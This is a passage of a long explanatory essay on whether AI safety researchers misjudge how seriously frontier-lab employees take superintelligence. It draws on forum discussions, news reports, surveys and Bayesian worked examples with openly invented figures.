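# Do AI safety researchers misjudge how seriously frontier labs take superintelligence, and how could we tell?

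## What it means for a frontier lab to take superintelligence seriously

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms the best human minds across nearly all fields. Safety researchers are the people, inside and outside the labs, whose main work is reducing risks from advanced AI. They have warned about superintelligence for well over a decade, and for much of that time most listeners dismissed them. Many safety researchers assume that the labs, at least, take superintelligence seriously because they are the ones building it.

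Safety researchers could be wrong about the labs in either direction, and each possibility has its defenders. The *overestimation claim* is that safety researchers overestimate how seriously lab staff, meaning everyone who works at a frontier lab, take superintelligence. In the discussion under *Irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees*, a commenter who works at OpenAI argued that for most people a job is just a job, and they have no strong beliefs about where their work is heading. The *underestimation claim* is that safety researchers underestimate how seriously lab staff take superintelligence. Its defenders can cite Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, who wrote in September 2026 that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

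Both claims concern second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what other people believe. Checking them requires measuring both what lab staff think and what safety researchers think lab staff think. If 40% of a lab's staff expect superintelligence within ten years, a safety researcher who guesses 70% has overestimated that share, and one who guesses 20% has underestimated it. In *The Three AI Pills* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says that a large percentage of frontier-lab employees expect AI to surpass people at almost everything within our natural lifetimes. This is a guess of the same kind, and it may be right, but nobody can tell without measuring what lab employees think.

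### AGI, superintelligence and the road between them

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence is more capable than AGI, but people who use both terms daily disagree about how much more. Mowshowitz defines it as AI that does approximately everything better than you. One commenter under his post objected that an AI able to do every job is merely AGI, and would reserve "superintelligence" for something close to technological maturity, the point at which there is little left to invent.

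The route from AGI to superintelligence that most worries safety researchers is recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems design and train their own more capable successors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the field's vocabulary, described its speed with a fraction:

growth in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While humans do the research, the effort grows about as fast as the budget and the staff. Once the AI does the research, every gain in its ability adds to the effort behind the next gain. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster still, and if it rises in proportion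 to intelligence, growth is linear. Bostrom expected recalcitrance to fall and concluded that a fast or medium-speed climb was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, lays out the argument premise by premise and finds it unconvincing.

Two people can agree that AI will soon do AI research and still disagree about what will follow. Another commenter on Mowshowitz's post argued that each significant step up in intelligence has required roughly ten times more training data, which would put superintelligence "quite a few years" after AGI. Others in the thread disputed the arithmetic.

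Bostrom also described three forms that superintelligence could take, which *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, summarizes:

- *Speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. At a thousand times human speed it would get through a year's thinking in under nine hours.
- *Collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds working together. Imagine a hundred thousand copies of one good chemist, each working on a different candidate drug.
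- *Quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. A chimpanzee with unlimited time would not arrive at calculus, and on some subjects we might be the chimpanzee.

Bostrom thought each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so all three could do the same things in the long run. But speed and collective superintelligence are easier to believe in than quality superintelligence. Anyone who has left a dozen coding agents running overnight has seen a small version of the first two, while nobody has encountered a mind of the third kind. Part of the dispute over Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is about whether the AI he describes is superintelligence in this third, stronger sense.

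### Five things "seriously" can mean

Someone who says that lab staff take superintelligence seriously could mean any of the following:

1. **They think it possible.** Machines could greatly outperform the best humans, at some date or other.
2. **They expect it within a stated time.** By 2030, say, or within fifteen years.
3. **They expect effects far beyond those of human experts.** Such an AI would do things that no team of specialists could do in anything like the same time, and the world would change accordingly.
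4. **They let it shape their work.** They choose projects or employers differently because of it, or raise it in meetings where it is unwelcome.
5. **They think it dangerous.** They give real weight to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

People hold some of these views without the others more often than one might expect. The commenter who wanted to reserve the word for technological maturity also insisted that believing in superintelligence doesn't commit anyone to a date. They put the chance of its invention at perhaps 50% by 2032, with another 25% taking ten to fifteen years more. They were fully convinced on the first and third points but still left a quarter of the probability for the 2040s or later.

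The third sense divides people who agree on the first two. Mowshowitz describes a group who expect AI to do most digital work but daily life to look fairly familiar, because they see bottlenecks everywhere, including scarce chips, slow experiments, and perhaps little benefit from intelligence beyond roughly that of a clever human. He thinks they are wrong, but calls the position reasonable for anyone who has worked through its implications. There is also a historical argument for their view. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, which suggests that adding minds doesn't produce proportionally more discoveries. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Either way, a lab researcher who finds the estimate persuasive could expect a datacenter full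 of brilliant AI chemists and still predict no more progress in chemistry than in a good decade.

Expecting superintelligence is also different from fearing it. Axios, in *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026), reported in February that most people at these companies remained bullish about steering the technology without damage to society. Lab staff who are afraid often express their fear as a "p(doom)", a personal probability that AI leads to catastrophe, but inside a lab 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). If managers proposed something reckless, someone who says 10% after months of thinking about how control might fail would probably behave very differently from someone who says it to mean "who knows".

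Letting the belief shape one's work is the hardest of the five to see from outside. In the discussion where the OpenAI employee commented, someone else distinguished two senses of caring about something: that it hugely affects your life, and that you form opinions about it, voice them or take more demanding action. That commenter guessed that most employees of AI companies don't care in the second sense, but admitted the guess was uninformed. Ordinary work is weak evidence either way. *If the superintelligence were near fallacy* argues that a lab aiming at superintelligence still has to raise money from investors who want to hear about advertising and online sales, so a believer and a nonbeliever may well work on the same product feature.

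Public statements tend to combine several senses of taking superintelligence seriously. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 after working at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that the people developing AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). His claim covers possibility, timing and danger at once, and "could" might mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. The two statements sound alike, but Coxon's covers the period to around 2030, while Hubinger's extends to around 2036.

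### One engineer, five answers

Dana, an invented engineer, keeps the training clusters running at a frontier lab. She is sure superintelligence is possible because she has watched the models overtake her at most of what she studied in college. When asked for a date, she says 2035, after a pause long enough to suggest that nobody has asked her before. She expects better medicine and the loss of many office jobs, but nothing that a very large number of human experts could not also achieve, because factories would still take years to build and drug trials years to run. None of this affects her work. She fixes failing hardware the same way she would at a bank. When asked about the danger, she says 10%, repeating the number she hears at lunch.

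Dana meets the first sense and, loosely, the second, but not the third or fourth. On the fifth, she answers as a believer would but has little to support her answer.

A survey that asked Dana about dates and catastrophe would record her as taking superintelligence seriously. A safety researcher who sat next to her on a long flight would probably conclude that she does not. Neither would be mistaken about her, because they would be measuring different things. Much of the disagreement between the overestimation and underestimation claims could arise in the same way, with one side counting answers on the second and fifth senses while the other looks for the third and fourth.

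### Which people at the lab

"The labs believe it" also leaves unclear who believes it. At least four groups matter. Leaders set the company's direction, and their statements are harder to interpret because they speak to investors and governments as well as their own staff. Capabilities researchers make the models more capable. Safety teams study how to keep the models under control. Commercial staff sell the product and support customers. A large company also has many engineers like Dana, whose work falls somewhere between these groups.

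Outsiders hear most about the views of safety teams, but those views are the least useful guide to what the rest of the lab thinks. People join safety teams because they already think advanced AI is dangerous. This is a selection effect, a difference between groups that arises from who joins, who stays or who answers. A commenter on *No one in the industry seems to think they are writing their own death warrant* compared it to finding that most theologians believe in God, and said that a researcher who switched from capabilities to alignment would be much better evidence.

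Even a careful safety researcher could greatly overestimate how many of a lab's employees expect superintelligence if most of the employees they know work on safety. In an invented example, a lab has 3,000 employees, 150 of them on safety teams. Within ten years, superintelligence is expected by 90% of the safety staff and 30% of everyone else, which comes to 990 people, or 33% of all employees. If a researcher knows ten employees, eight of them on safety teams, on average about 78% of those ten will expect it, more than double the true share. A critic who knows the same lab through its sales force could underestimate the share instead.

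Press portraits have a similar weakness. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts an average manager, who uses AI to write better emails, with an Anthropic data scientist who spends all day with the models and the evenings discussing whether they will cure cancer or destroy humankind. Such people surely exist, but the example doesn't show whether other employees, such as payroll staff, are like them.

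Marks also said that, in general, the more senior employees were, the more concerned they were. If he is right, a headcount of believers would understate how common belief is among the people who make decisions. Growth also makes it hard to generalize about a lab. The OpenAI commenter said that the company had roughly doubled every year since they joined, and that clusters of new hires brought the culture of Google or Amazon with them.

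What lab staff believe is only partial evidence of what the lab does, and vice versa. *Irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees* argues that a firm can take a gamble that every one of its employees would rather avoid, because it hires people who will not object or because no one person can stop it.

### Why anyone needs to know

Which argument will persuade a lab researcher depends on what they already expect from superintelligence. In his main appeal, Coxon asked other lab researchers whether they want to start a superintelligent training run "without a rigorous understanding of its mind" (Fortune, 2026). That could move someone who already expects drastic effects but has avoided thinking about them. It would do little for Dana, who doesn't expect such drastic effects and first needs an argument about what a mind far above the human level could do. There may not be time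 to try both arguments. Nikola Jurkovic, a safety researcher, thinks it more likely than not that the companies will start a loop of recursive self-improvement within three years.

The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, divides the safety community into people who think superintelligence is inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first, and people who think nobody should race to build it. Both camps believe in superintelligence. Knowing that many people at a lab believe in it therefore doesn't tell someone considering a job there whether their colleagues would support slowing down, or tell an opponent of the lab whether there are allies inside.

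A lab's belief in superintelligence can be a reason to regulate the lab. The computer scientist Cal Newport does not believe in superintelligence, but in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* he favors intervention because he thinks the labs do believe in it, and that their commitment to the idea leaves them incapable of reforming themselves. This argument works only if the labs are sincere. If their talk of superintelligence were mostly marketing, customers and investors could presumably end it by losing interest.

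Much AI policy does not depend on whether lab staff take superintelligence seriously. Mowshowitz argues that believing in AGI is enough to justify most of what governments were seriously considering in August 2026, including safety testing, transparency rules and outside audits. He thinks only people who want measures that require real sacrifices, up to an international pause, need others to believe in superintelligence as well. Those people would lose a lot by misjudging what lab staff believe.

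## The argument that lab staff believe in superintelligence less than safety researchers think

The main argument for the overestimation claim accuses safety researchers of a double standard. They know from long experience how people react to talk of superintelligence, and they expect an economist or a civil servant to shrug. Yet many of them expect an engineer at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to be a believer. In steps, the argument is:

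1. Safety researchers have spent years watching people dismiss superintelligence, including people who work on machine learning.
2. Lab staff come largely from the same machine-learning profession and respond to the same social pressures.
3. Talk of AGI has become respectable in that profession, so it is weak evidence that the speaker is convinced of anything.
4. Safety researchers nevertheless take such talk at face value when it comes from lab staff.
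5. Therefore safety researchers think lab staff take superintelligence more seriously than the staff really do.

The conclusion is a little stronger than the premises support. They show at most that safety researchers have poor grounds for their estimate. Someone who guesses from lunchtime chatter that 40% of a lab expects superintelligence has poor evidence, but the figure could still be right. Showing that the estimate is too high also requires some reason to think that real conviction is rarer than safety researchers suppose.

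### Years of dismissal

Most people who have worked on AI safety for long would agree that others have dismissed them. Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, recalls in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that machine-learning researchers could find endless ways to dismiss old arguments about AGI on the forum LessWrong as not careful enough. Critics can always raise that objection, because any argument about a machine nobody has built will have gaps. Zvi Mowshowitz describes a similar experience in *The Three AI Pills*. When he mentioned exotic possibilities such as self-replicating nanotechnology, people attacked that one claim and used it to dismiss everything else he had said. He has mostly stopped mentioning them, though he still thinks they are rather likely.

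Safety researchers met the same reaction inside at least one lab. Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), a history of how AI safety research became entangled with capabilities research, describes DeepMind in 2018 and 2019. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, had set up a technical safety team and a secretive AGI team, which some staff nicknamed the "danger team". Both teams took AGI far more seriously than the rest of the company and had trouble recruiting as a result. The safety team mainly hired people without a traditional machine-learning background. The AGI team consisted mostly of research engineers, because too few research scientists wanted to focus on AGI. In 2019 Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, gave a talk arguing that AGI was about six years away. Ngo's impression is that almost nobody at the company except Legg was sympathetic.

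That is one person's memory of one lab several years before ChatGPT. It does show that people at the time could work for a company with AGI ambitions without believing in AGI.

Why people dismissed the idea matters more to the argument than how often they did. Some had technical grounds for doubt in 2019, and they were not simply being timid. Leike's six years have passed, and Ngo says the forecast was right about the direction of progress but literally wrong about the date. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, still objects to the idea that superintelligence implies something close to omnipotence, which is an arguable position. If machine-learning researchers doubted superintelligence for reasons like these, better models should have changed some of their minds, and lab staff saw those models first. If they doubted it mainly because it was embarrassing, the change since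 then has been in what they can say without embarrassment. The overestimation argument needs this second explanation to be true of many people.

### Lab staff and their profession

In *What just happened?*, Ngo applies the second explanation to almost every capabilities researcher. He writes that we should see them as steered mainly by local incentives and by who holds power, so much that they cannot seriously consider unconventional strategies. He says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he himself joined OpenAI. He also admits to having voted down a forum post critical of the AI companies, probably because he was afraid that safety researchers would alienate OpenAI. He remembers many cases at OpenAI of people urging colleagues to be more careful in order to preserve their political capital, when mostly they were scared of angering Sam Altman, the chief executive.

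These reports of fear and ambition suggest that what people say at a lab depends heavily on who is listening, though they aren't direct evidence of what anyone thought about superintelligence. The same habit of fitting in can also produce opposite behavior in different places. A university researcher who talked about AGI in 2018 risked looking foolish, while an engineer today whose chief executive talks about it in public risks very little by joining in and may well benefit. The researcher's silence and the engineer's enthusiasm could both come from people who have barely thought about the subject.

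One reply is that people who say things to fit in often come to believe them. A commenter on *What just happened?* argued that people don't cleanly separate their desires from their beliefs, so money and status influence even the beliefs they never voice. In the commenter's account, people's beliefs shift until a well-paid job looks harmless or even helpful, and hardly anyone decides to help kill everybody for money. If this is right, an engineer who started saying "AGI" to fit in may now sincerely expect it, and conviction and conformity are less distinct than the argument requires.

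The drift would presumably be selective, though, because believing that your work will transform the world makes the job feel more important, while believing that it may well kill your children makes the job harder to do. So we might expect lab staff to become sincere about the power of AI faster than about its danger. They would then be serious in some of the senses that safety researchers care about and rather casual in others.

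Selective hiring is a better reason to doubt that lab staff resemble the rest of their profession. Legg had given talks warning about AGI risk before he co-founded DeepMind, and people who wanted to build AGI had few other places to go when most of their colleagues thought the goal was silly. A company that attracts these people will have more believers than a university department, regardless of social pressure.

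But that advantage shrinks as a lab grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of a young lab's staff expect superintelligence, and that the lab then doubles in size every year by hiring from a profession in which 10% do. If nobody leaves or changes their mind, the share who expect it falls to 45% after one year, about 28% after two and 19% after three. A safety researcher whose friends all joined at the start would remember a lab where most people expected superintelligence, though about four in five of its current staff do not. The OpenAI employee who said the company had roughly doubled every year was describing this kind of growth. However, new hires can change their minds after they arrive, and they have more reason to than most people if they see each new model before the public does.

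### What talk of AGI is worth

Under the safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic's short posts on LessWrong, two commenters argued over what talk about AGI shows. They were discussing whether persuading one more person to work on AI safety speeds up AI. The first commenter thought it used to, because when few machine-learning researchers took AGI seriously, the safety community made up a large share of those who did and ended up helping to create the labs. Now, the commenter said, AGI is "in the water supply" at the labs and among many machine-learning researchers, so one more person should make much less difference. The commenter acknowledged that this was not clear-cut and asked for theoretical arguments or data.

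The second commenter objected to the term "AGI-pilled", slang for someone who has accepted that AGI is coming, because it lumps together people who try to think for themselves about advanced AI and people who follow prestige. In this commenter's view, most machine-learning researchers who now talk about AGI do so because it has become socially acceptable. As evidence, the commenter said that most researchers who might be called AGI-pilled, including those at DeepMind and OpenAI, don't take recursive self-improvement or superintelligence seriously, "because that's still socially weird". The commenter added that Anthropic's people tend to take both significantly more seriously, and that this has helped the company catch up with its rivals.

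The two commenters disagree less about lab staff than they seem to, because someone can be immersed in the idea of AGI at work every day and still never think about what would come after it. The second commenter's view could also be consistent with *The Three AI Pills*, in which Mowshowitz writes that a large percentage of frontier-lab employees expect superintelligence. If the true figure were 40%, that would be a large percentage but still a minority. None of the three gives a number, so it is hard to say whether they disagree at all.

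The second commenter's argument also closely resembles Ngo's view that capabilities researchers follow local incentives. The commenter may be Ngo. If so, both accounts come from one person who has worked at two labs, and they don't independently support each other.

Recursive self-improvement looks much less socially weird than it did. Nate Silver reported in a footnote to his 2024 book *On the Edge* that Altman had called self-improving AI "really scary" and said OpenAI wasn't pursuing it. This confused Jurkovic, who had the impression that automating AI research was explicitly part of OpenAI's plan, and he guessed that Silver and Altman had misunderstood each other. In February 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote plainly in *Import AI 443* that automating AI research and development was the implicit goal of many frontier labs, and in some cases the explicit one. In May, Anthropic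 hired OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy to lead a team working on recursive self-improvement, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic hires OpenAI co-founder Karpathy to lead recursive self-improvement team* (2026).

Ambitious researchers don't need to avoid discussing a topic that has its own team and a famous person in charge, so the claim that lab researchers shun recursive self-improvement because it is weird has probably aged badly, at least at Anthropic. But their willingness to discuss it doesn't settle whether they believe in it. If the second commenter is right about why researchers began to talk about AGI, the same thing could now be happening with recursive self-improvement, and we will learn less from talk about it as it becomes normal. If a DeepMind researcher said in 2019 that AGI was six years off, you learned something about him, but you would learn very little from the same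 statement now.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" also has more than one meaning. Someone who replied to Jurkovic suggested that Altman might have been ruling out a model that continuously improves itself without human intervention, while being happy for each generation of models to help build the next. A researcher could work on the milder version for years and think of it as very good tooling. Safety researchers who hear that this person "works on recursive self-improvement" would probably assume it means the fully autonomous version.

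Lab researchers should be more candid in private than in public, because they have less of an audience to impress. Technology writer Jasmine Sun has held long off-the-record interviews with researchers at frontier labs. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of a podcast conversation with her, Sun asks them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs. Almost none of them had any idea. They told her that it was a scary time and that mass job displacement was coming. This is good evidence that their expectations of AI are sincere. But AGI alone would be enough to put most office workers out of a job, so researchers could give these answers without expecting AI to go far beyond the human level.

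Public statements can also understate what a speaker believes. Altman has said that life won't change much after the singularity, the point at which AI progress moves beyond human control or prediction. Mowshowitz reads this as reassurance for the audience from someone who knows better. If he is right, people who take Altman literally will underestimate how seriously he takes superintelligence. By contrast, an aggregator relayed a June 2026 post claiming that the heads of Microsoft, Meta and Google "don't really believe in superintelligence". The claim is second-hand and, even if accurate, would be weak evidence about their staff. But if staff take their cue from the top, as the conformity argument requires, it would be a reason to expect less belief at those companies than at Anthropic.

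### Do safety researchers take the talk at face value?

Some writing on AI safety relies on the apparent beliefs of people in the field. In the discussion under *The basic argument for AI safety*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor argued that we should think superintelligence more likely to arrive in decades that already contain surprising progress in AI and a fair number of experts who "appear to take seriously" the possibility that more of the same could soon lead to superintelligence. The second sign, unlike the first, depends on the experts' sincerity, and appearing to take the possibility seriously doesn't establish that. If many of the experts talk that way because their colleagues do, a hundred of them provide little more evidence than the first few.

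Lab staff may also agree with safety researchers partly because safety researchers influenced them. According to Ngo's history in *What just happened?*, people from the safety community shaped all three leading labs. If a safety researcher's ideas help to found a lab and its staff then repeat those ideas, treating the staff's agreement as the independent judgment of machine-learning experts would count the same opinion twice.

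Other safety writers start by asking why anyone would build something they believe to be deadly. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses the cynical answer that the builders assume somebody else will do it anyway, so they might as well get rich first. The page says this may be partly true and imagines an engineer who thinks superintelligence will probably kill everyone. Such engineers may exist. But if most people at a lab are like Dana, the engineer who says 10% because she hears it at lunch, we should first ask how many of the builders believe they are building superintelligence.

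Many safety researchers, including Ngo, are suspicious. When Jurkovic posted the passage about Altman, someone replied that it was reasonable not to trust what Altman says in general.

This premise is the weakest part of the argument. Some safety researchers do have the habit it describes, but nobody in these exchanges has measured how common it is. A critic who calls safety researchers naive about lab staff is guessing at other people's beliefs from impressions, much as safety researchers are accused of doing.

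### The inference in numbers

How much should you learn about somebody from hearing them talk seriously about AGI? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer once you supply three numbers:

P(convinced | talks) = P(talks | convinced) × P(convinced) ÷ P(talks)

The vertical bar means "given that". P(convinced) is your estimate, before hearing any staff speak, of the share who really expect superintelligence. P(talks) is the share of staff who talk seriously about AGI, whether or not they are convinced.

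The figures in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 are convinced. Suppose also that 95% of the convinced talk seriously about AGI, and so do 60% of the rest, because the people around them do. That makes 95 convinced talkers and 540 unconvinced ones. If you hear an employee talk this way, the chance that they are convinced rises only slightly, from 10% to 15% (95 ÷ 635).

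Now change one number at a time:

| Convinced, per 1,000 staff | Convinced who talk | Unconvinced who talk | Chance that a talker is convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 540 (60% of the rest) | 15% |
| 100 | 95 | 90 (10% of the rest) | 51% |
| 400 | 380 | 360 (60% of the rest) | 51% |
| 400 | 380 | 60 (10% of the rest) | 86% |

If talking about AGI is still embarrassing enough that only 10% of unconvinced staff do it, a staff member who talks about it has a 51% chance of being convinced. The chance is also 51% if staff can talk about AGI without embarrassment but the lab hires so many believers that 40% of its staff are convinced to begin with.

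Those two results match because, in the odds form of the rule, you multiply the starting odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as often convinced people talk this way as unconvinced people do. In the first case the starting odds are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 95 ÷ 60, or about 1.6. Making talk embarrassing raises the ratio to 9.5, and raising the convinced share to 40% raises the starting odds to 2 to 3. Either change multiplies one of the two numbers by six, and so the final odds too.

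The first two rows describe, very roughly, the mistake that the overestimation argument attributes to safety researchers. Someone who learned to judge machine-learning colleagues' beliefs when AGI was an embarrassing subject would have been right to think that a colleague who raised it was more likely than not a believer. If they kept the habit after the subject became respectable, they would now put the chance that such a colleague believes at 51% when they should put it at 15%. They could make this mistake without anyone lying to them, just by not noticing that talking about AGI no longer risked embarrassment.

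In this example, silence is stronger evidence than talk. Of the 365 people in the first row who don't talk seriously about AGI, only 5 are convinced, so a quiet colleague has about a 1.4% chance of being convinced. But that result depends heavily on the assumption that nearly all convinced people talk. Suppose instead that half of them keep quiet, perhaps because they have learned, as Mowshowitz did, that people dismiss the rest of what they say if they include the strangest part. Then 50 convinced people and 540 unconvinced people talk, and hearing someone talk seriously about AGI *lowers* the chance that they are convinced, from 10% to about 8.5%.

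### When a double standard is fair

Suppose a safety researcher hears "we'll have AGI by 2030" from a data scientist at a bank and from an engineer at a frontier lab. Is she being inconsistent if she assumes that the data scientist picked it up from podcasts but the engineer sincerely believes it?

She may be justified in treating the same words differently at the lab and the bank. If she has good reason to think that the lab hires believers and the bank doesn't, she should start by assuming a larger share of believers at the lab, and the same words will then lead her to different conclusions. She could also have reason to think that this engineer risked something by speaking, for instance because he was talking to a manager who wanted to hear about next quarter's product.

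She can't rely only on the fact that he works at a lab. Talking about AGI is ordinary at the lab but may still seem odd at the bank, and on that difference alone, the data scientist's words are stronger evidence of belief than the engineer's. Suppose only 2% of the bank's staff are convinced, and 10% of its unconvinced staff talk this way. If 95% of the convinced talk this way, as before, the data scientist has about a 16% chance of being a believer, compared with 15% for the engineer in the first row of the table. The chances are about equal, even though a much smaller share of the bank's staff are convinced, because a smaller share of the unconvinced there talk this way.

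Her starting share also has to come from something other than the talk. If she thinks 40% of the lab is convinced because so many people there talk about AGI, and then counts the engineer's remark as further evidence, she has used the same evidence twice. Because such talk is weak evidence, it can justify real confidence only if her starting share is already high. To finish at 70%, she would have to begin at about 60%, so she would already have to think most of the lab was convinced before she had listened to anybody.

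The labs may also differ from one another as much as they differ from banks. If 40% of Anthropic's staff are convinced and 10% of another lab's are, the same remark at a similar lunch implies a 51% chance that the speaker is convinced at Anthropic and a 15% chance at the other lab. These figures come from the table, since the commenter who thought Anthropic's people took superintelligence more seriously didn't offer any. But a safety researcher who knows Anthropic well and the other labs slightly could be right about every person she has met and badly wrong about the labs as a whole.

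The same standard applies to safety researchers, who also have colleagues to impress. In another discussion under Jurkovic's short posts, about people who say how soon they expect AGI, a commenter argued that nearly all of them would admit under close questioning that they are deferring to someone else or going on a gut feeling. The commenter thought that very few people, including those who work on AI safety, make sweeping changes to their lives because of their stated beliefs unless the change also brings them money, status or company. Almost everyone at a safety organization talks seriously about superintelligence, including those who are only repeating what others say, so such talk is about as poor a guide to who believes it as it is at a lab. But a safety organization starts with a larger share of believers, since people rarely take a job preventing a catastrophe that they think is impossible.

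## The argument that lab staff believe in it more than their critics think

Lab staff use each new model before the public does, remember what the models of two years earlier got wrong, and hear what their colleagues say in private. Their critics mostly see product launches, funding rounds and interviews with chief executives. A critic who hears a warning about extinction from a company that is raising billions of dollars will naturally look for a commercial motive and easily find one. If the warning was sincere, the critic has underestimated how seriously people at the lab take superintelligence. Repeating the warning won't help, because the critic will see it as more marketing.

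Many of the critics who reason this way are academics, journalists and members of the public who doubt that superintelligence is coming at all, rather than safety researchers. A safety researcher who underestimates lab staff is more likely to accept that they expect superintelligence but doubt that they take its dangers seriously. So evidence that the warnings are more than marketing could refute a skeptical journalist without resolving the safety researcher's doubt.

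### What a lab employee told an outsider

*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* was written by someone who had not thought much about AI risk before reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and who started out suspicious. The argument for existential risk seemed too convenient for AI executives, because it made their products sound powerful and drew attention away from problems that AI was already causing, and because the proposed remedy was more AI research.

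A commenter who works at a frontier lab replied that, from the inside, it was "very clear" that the worries did not come from hype, and that people who know more about the technology generally become more worried. The commenter allowed that executives might be insincere, but thought that if so, they were trying to placate employees with real concerns, and that impressing investors had little to do with it.

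This reverses the account in which lab staff talk about AGI because their chief executive does. If the commenter is right, some chief executives talk about danger because their staff would object if they didn't. Both could happen in one company, but the difference would show if the leaders ever changed their message. Staff who had been following the chief executive would adopt the new message, while staff with their own convictions would complain or leave.

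The employee also offered the outsider evidence that anyone could check:

- The labs that talk most about catastrophic risk are also the most willing to take costly steps, such as hiring many safety researchers or supporting regulation that the rest of the industry opposes. Meta, which the employee did not think of as a model of integrity, hardly mentions such risks.
- People often quit well-paid jobs at AI companies to speak out.
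- Executives tend to discuss existential risk while their lab is small and grow quieter as commercial pressure builds. Junior employees, whose words get less scrutiny, talk about it much more.

The outsider was mostly unconvinced. The cost of even a large safety team seemed negligible next to the money in AI, and the labs' commitments seemed purely internal. The outsider could recall about three resignations, and compared them to the one or two officials who quit any presidential administration in protest. The outsider agreed that a researcher who gives up stock sends a credible signal, but thought all the colleagues who stay send the opposite one. The outsider would be convinced only by something that threatened a company's valuation.

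The point about valuation is fair, but the colleagues who stay are weaker evidence than the outsider supposed. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone may still stay because they think a less careful person would take over the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of believers stay in a given year and 99% of everyone else does. Learning that somebody stayed then multiplies the odds that they are a believer by 0.96 (95 ÷ 99), so a 40% chance would fall to 39%.

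I find no commercial story that explains the talk of junior staff very well.

An engineer's forum post has almost no effect on a share price, and a company that wanted to advertise through fear would presumably use someone investors listen to. Such posts are also the part of the employee's evidence that bears most directly on staff, though they cover only the staff who post.

The claim that people who know more worry more is harder to assess, because it could refer to knowledge of the models or of the arguments about risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Expertise also doesn't guarantee worry. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, but only Hinton and Bengio are worried.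 And worry could lead to knowledge rather than the reverse, since people who are already worried have more reason to study the subject.

### The hype hypothesis

The hype hypothesis is that people at AI companies talk of doom because it attracts money and attention. Its most persuasive advocates do not accuse anyone of lying. Jacob Coxon insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt, and Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, replies in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be both alarm and advertisement, "intentional or not". He argues that investors who have paid for the most powerful technology in history want to hear that they are getting it, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilization. He adds that prominent researchers and executives issued much the same warning in an open letter in March 2023,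 and that hundreds of billions of dollars have gone into AI since.

Richard Seymour makes a similar case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He uses the term "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Seymour thinks people are confused when they attribute goals of its own to a language model, but he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Evan Hubinger believe what they say.

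Serazio and Seymour could therefore be entirely right about the effect of the warnings even if lab staff fully believe them. The hypothesis counts against belief only if it claims that the speakers would say something else if predicting doom didn't benefit their companies. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes three such motives that people attribute to the companies: making their products sound powerful, distracting the public from nearer harms such as plagiarism and water use, and getting governments to restrict AI to a few large firms. He calls all three stories clearly false.

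One of his reasons is that experts with nothing to sell are just as concerned. He cites a 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences, also presented in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Most were academics, and over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. In the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance, depending on how they asked. Professors can hold this view without stock options, so we don't need stock options to explain why an engineer at OpenAI holds it.

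"Just as concerned" probably goes too far, though. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 researchers in the summer of 2024 what one thing about AI worried them most, and only 3% named existential risk. The two surveys are compatible, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% when asked for a number and still worry more about misinformation. But such an estimate may reflect very little worry.

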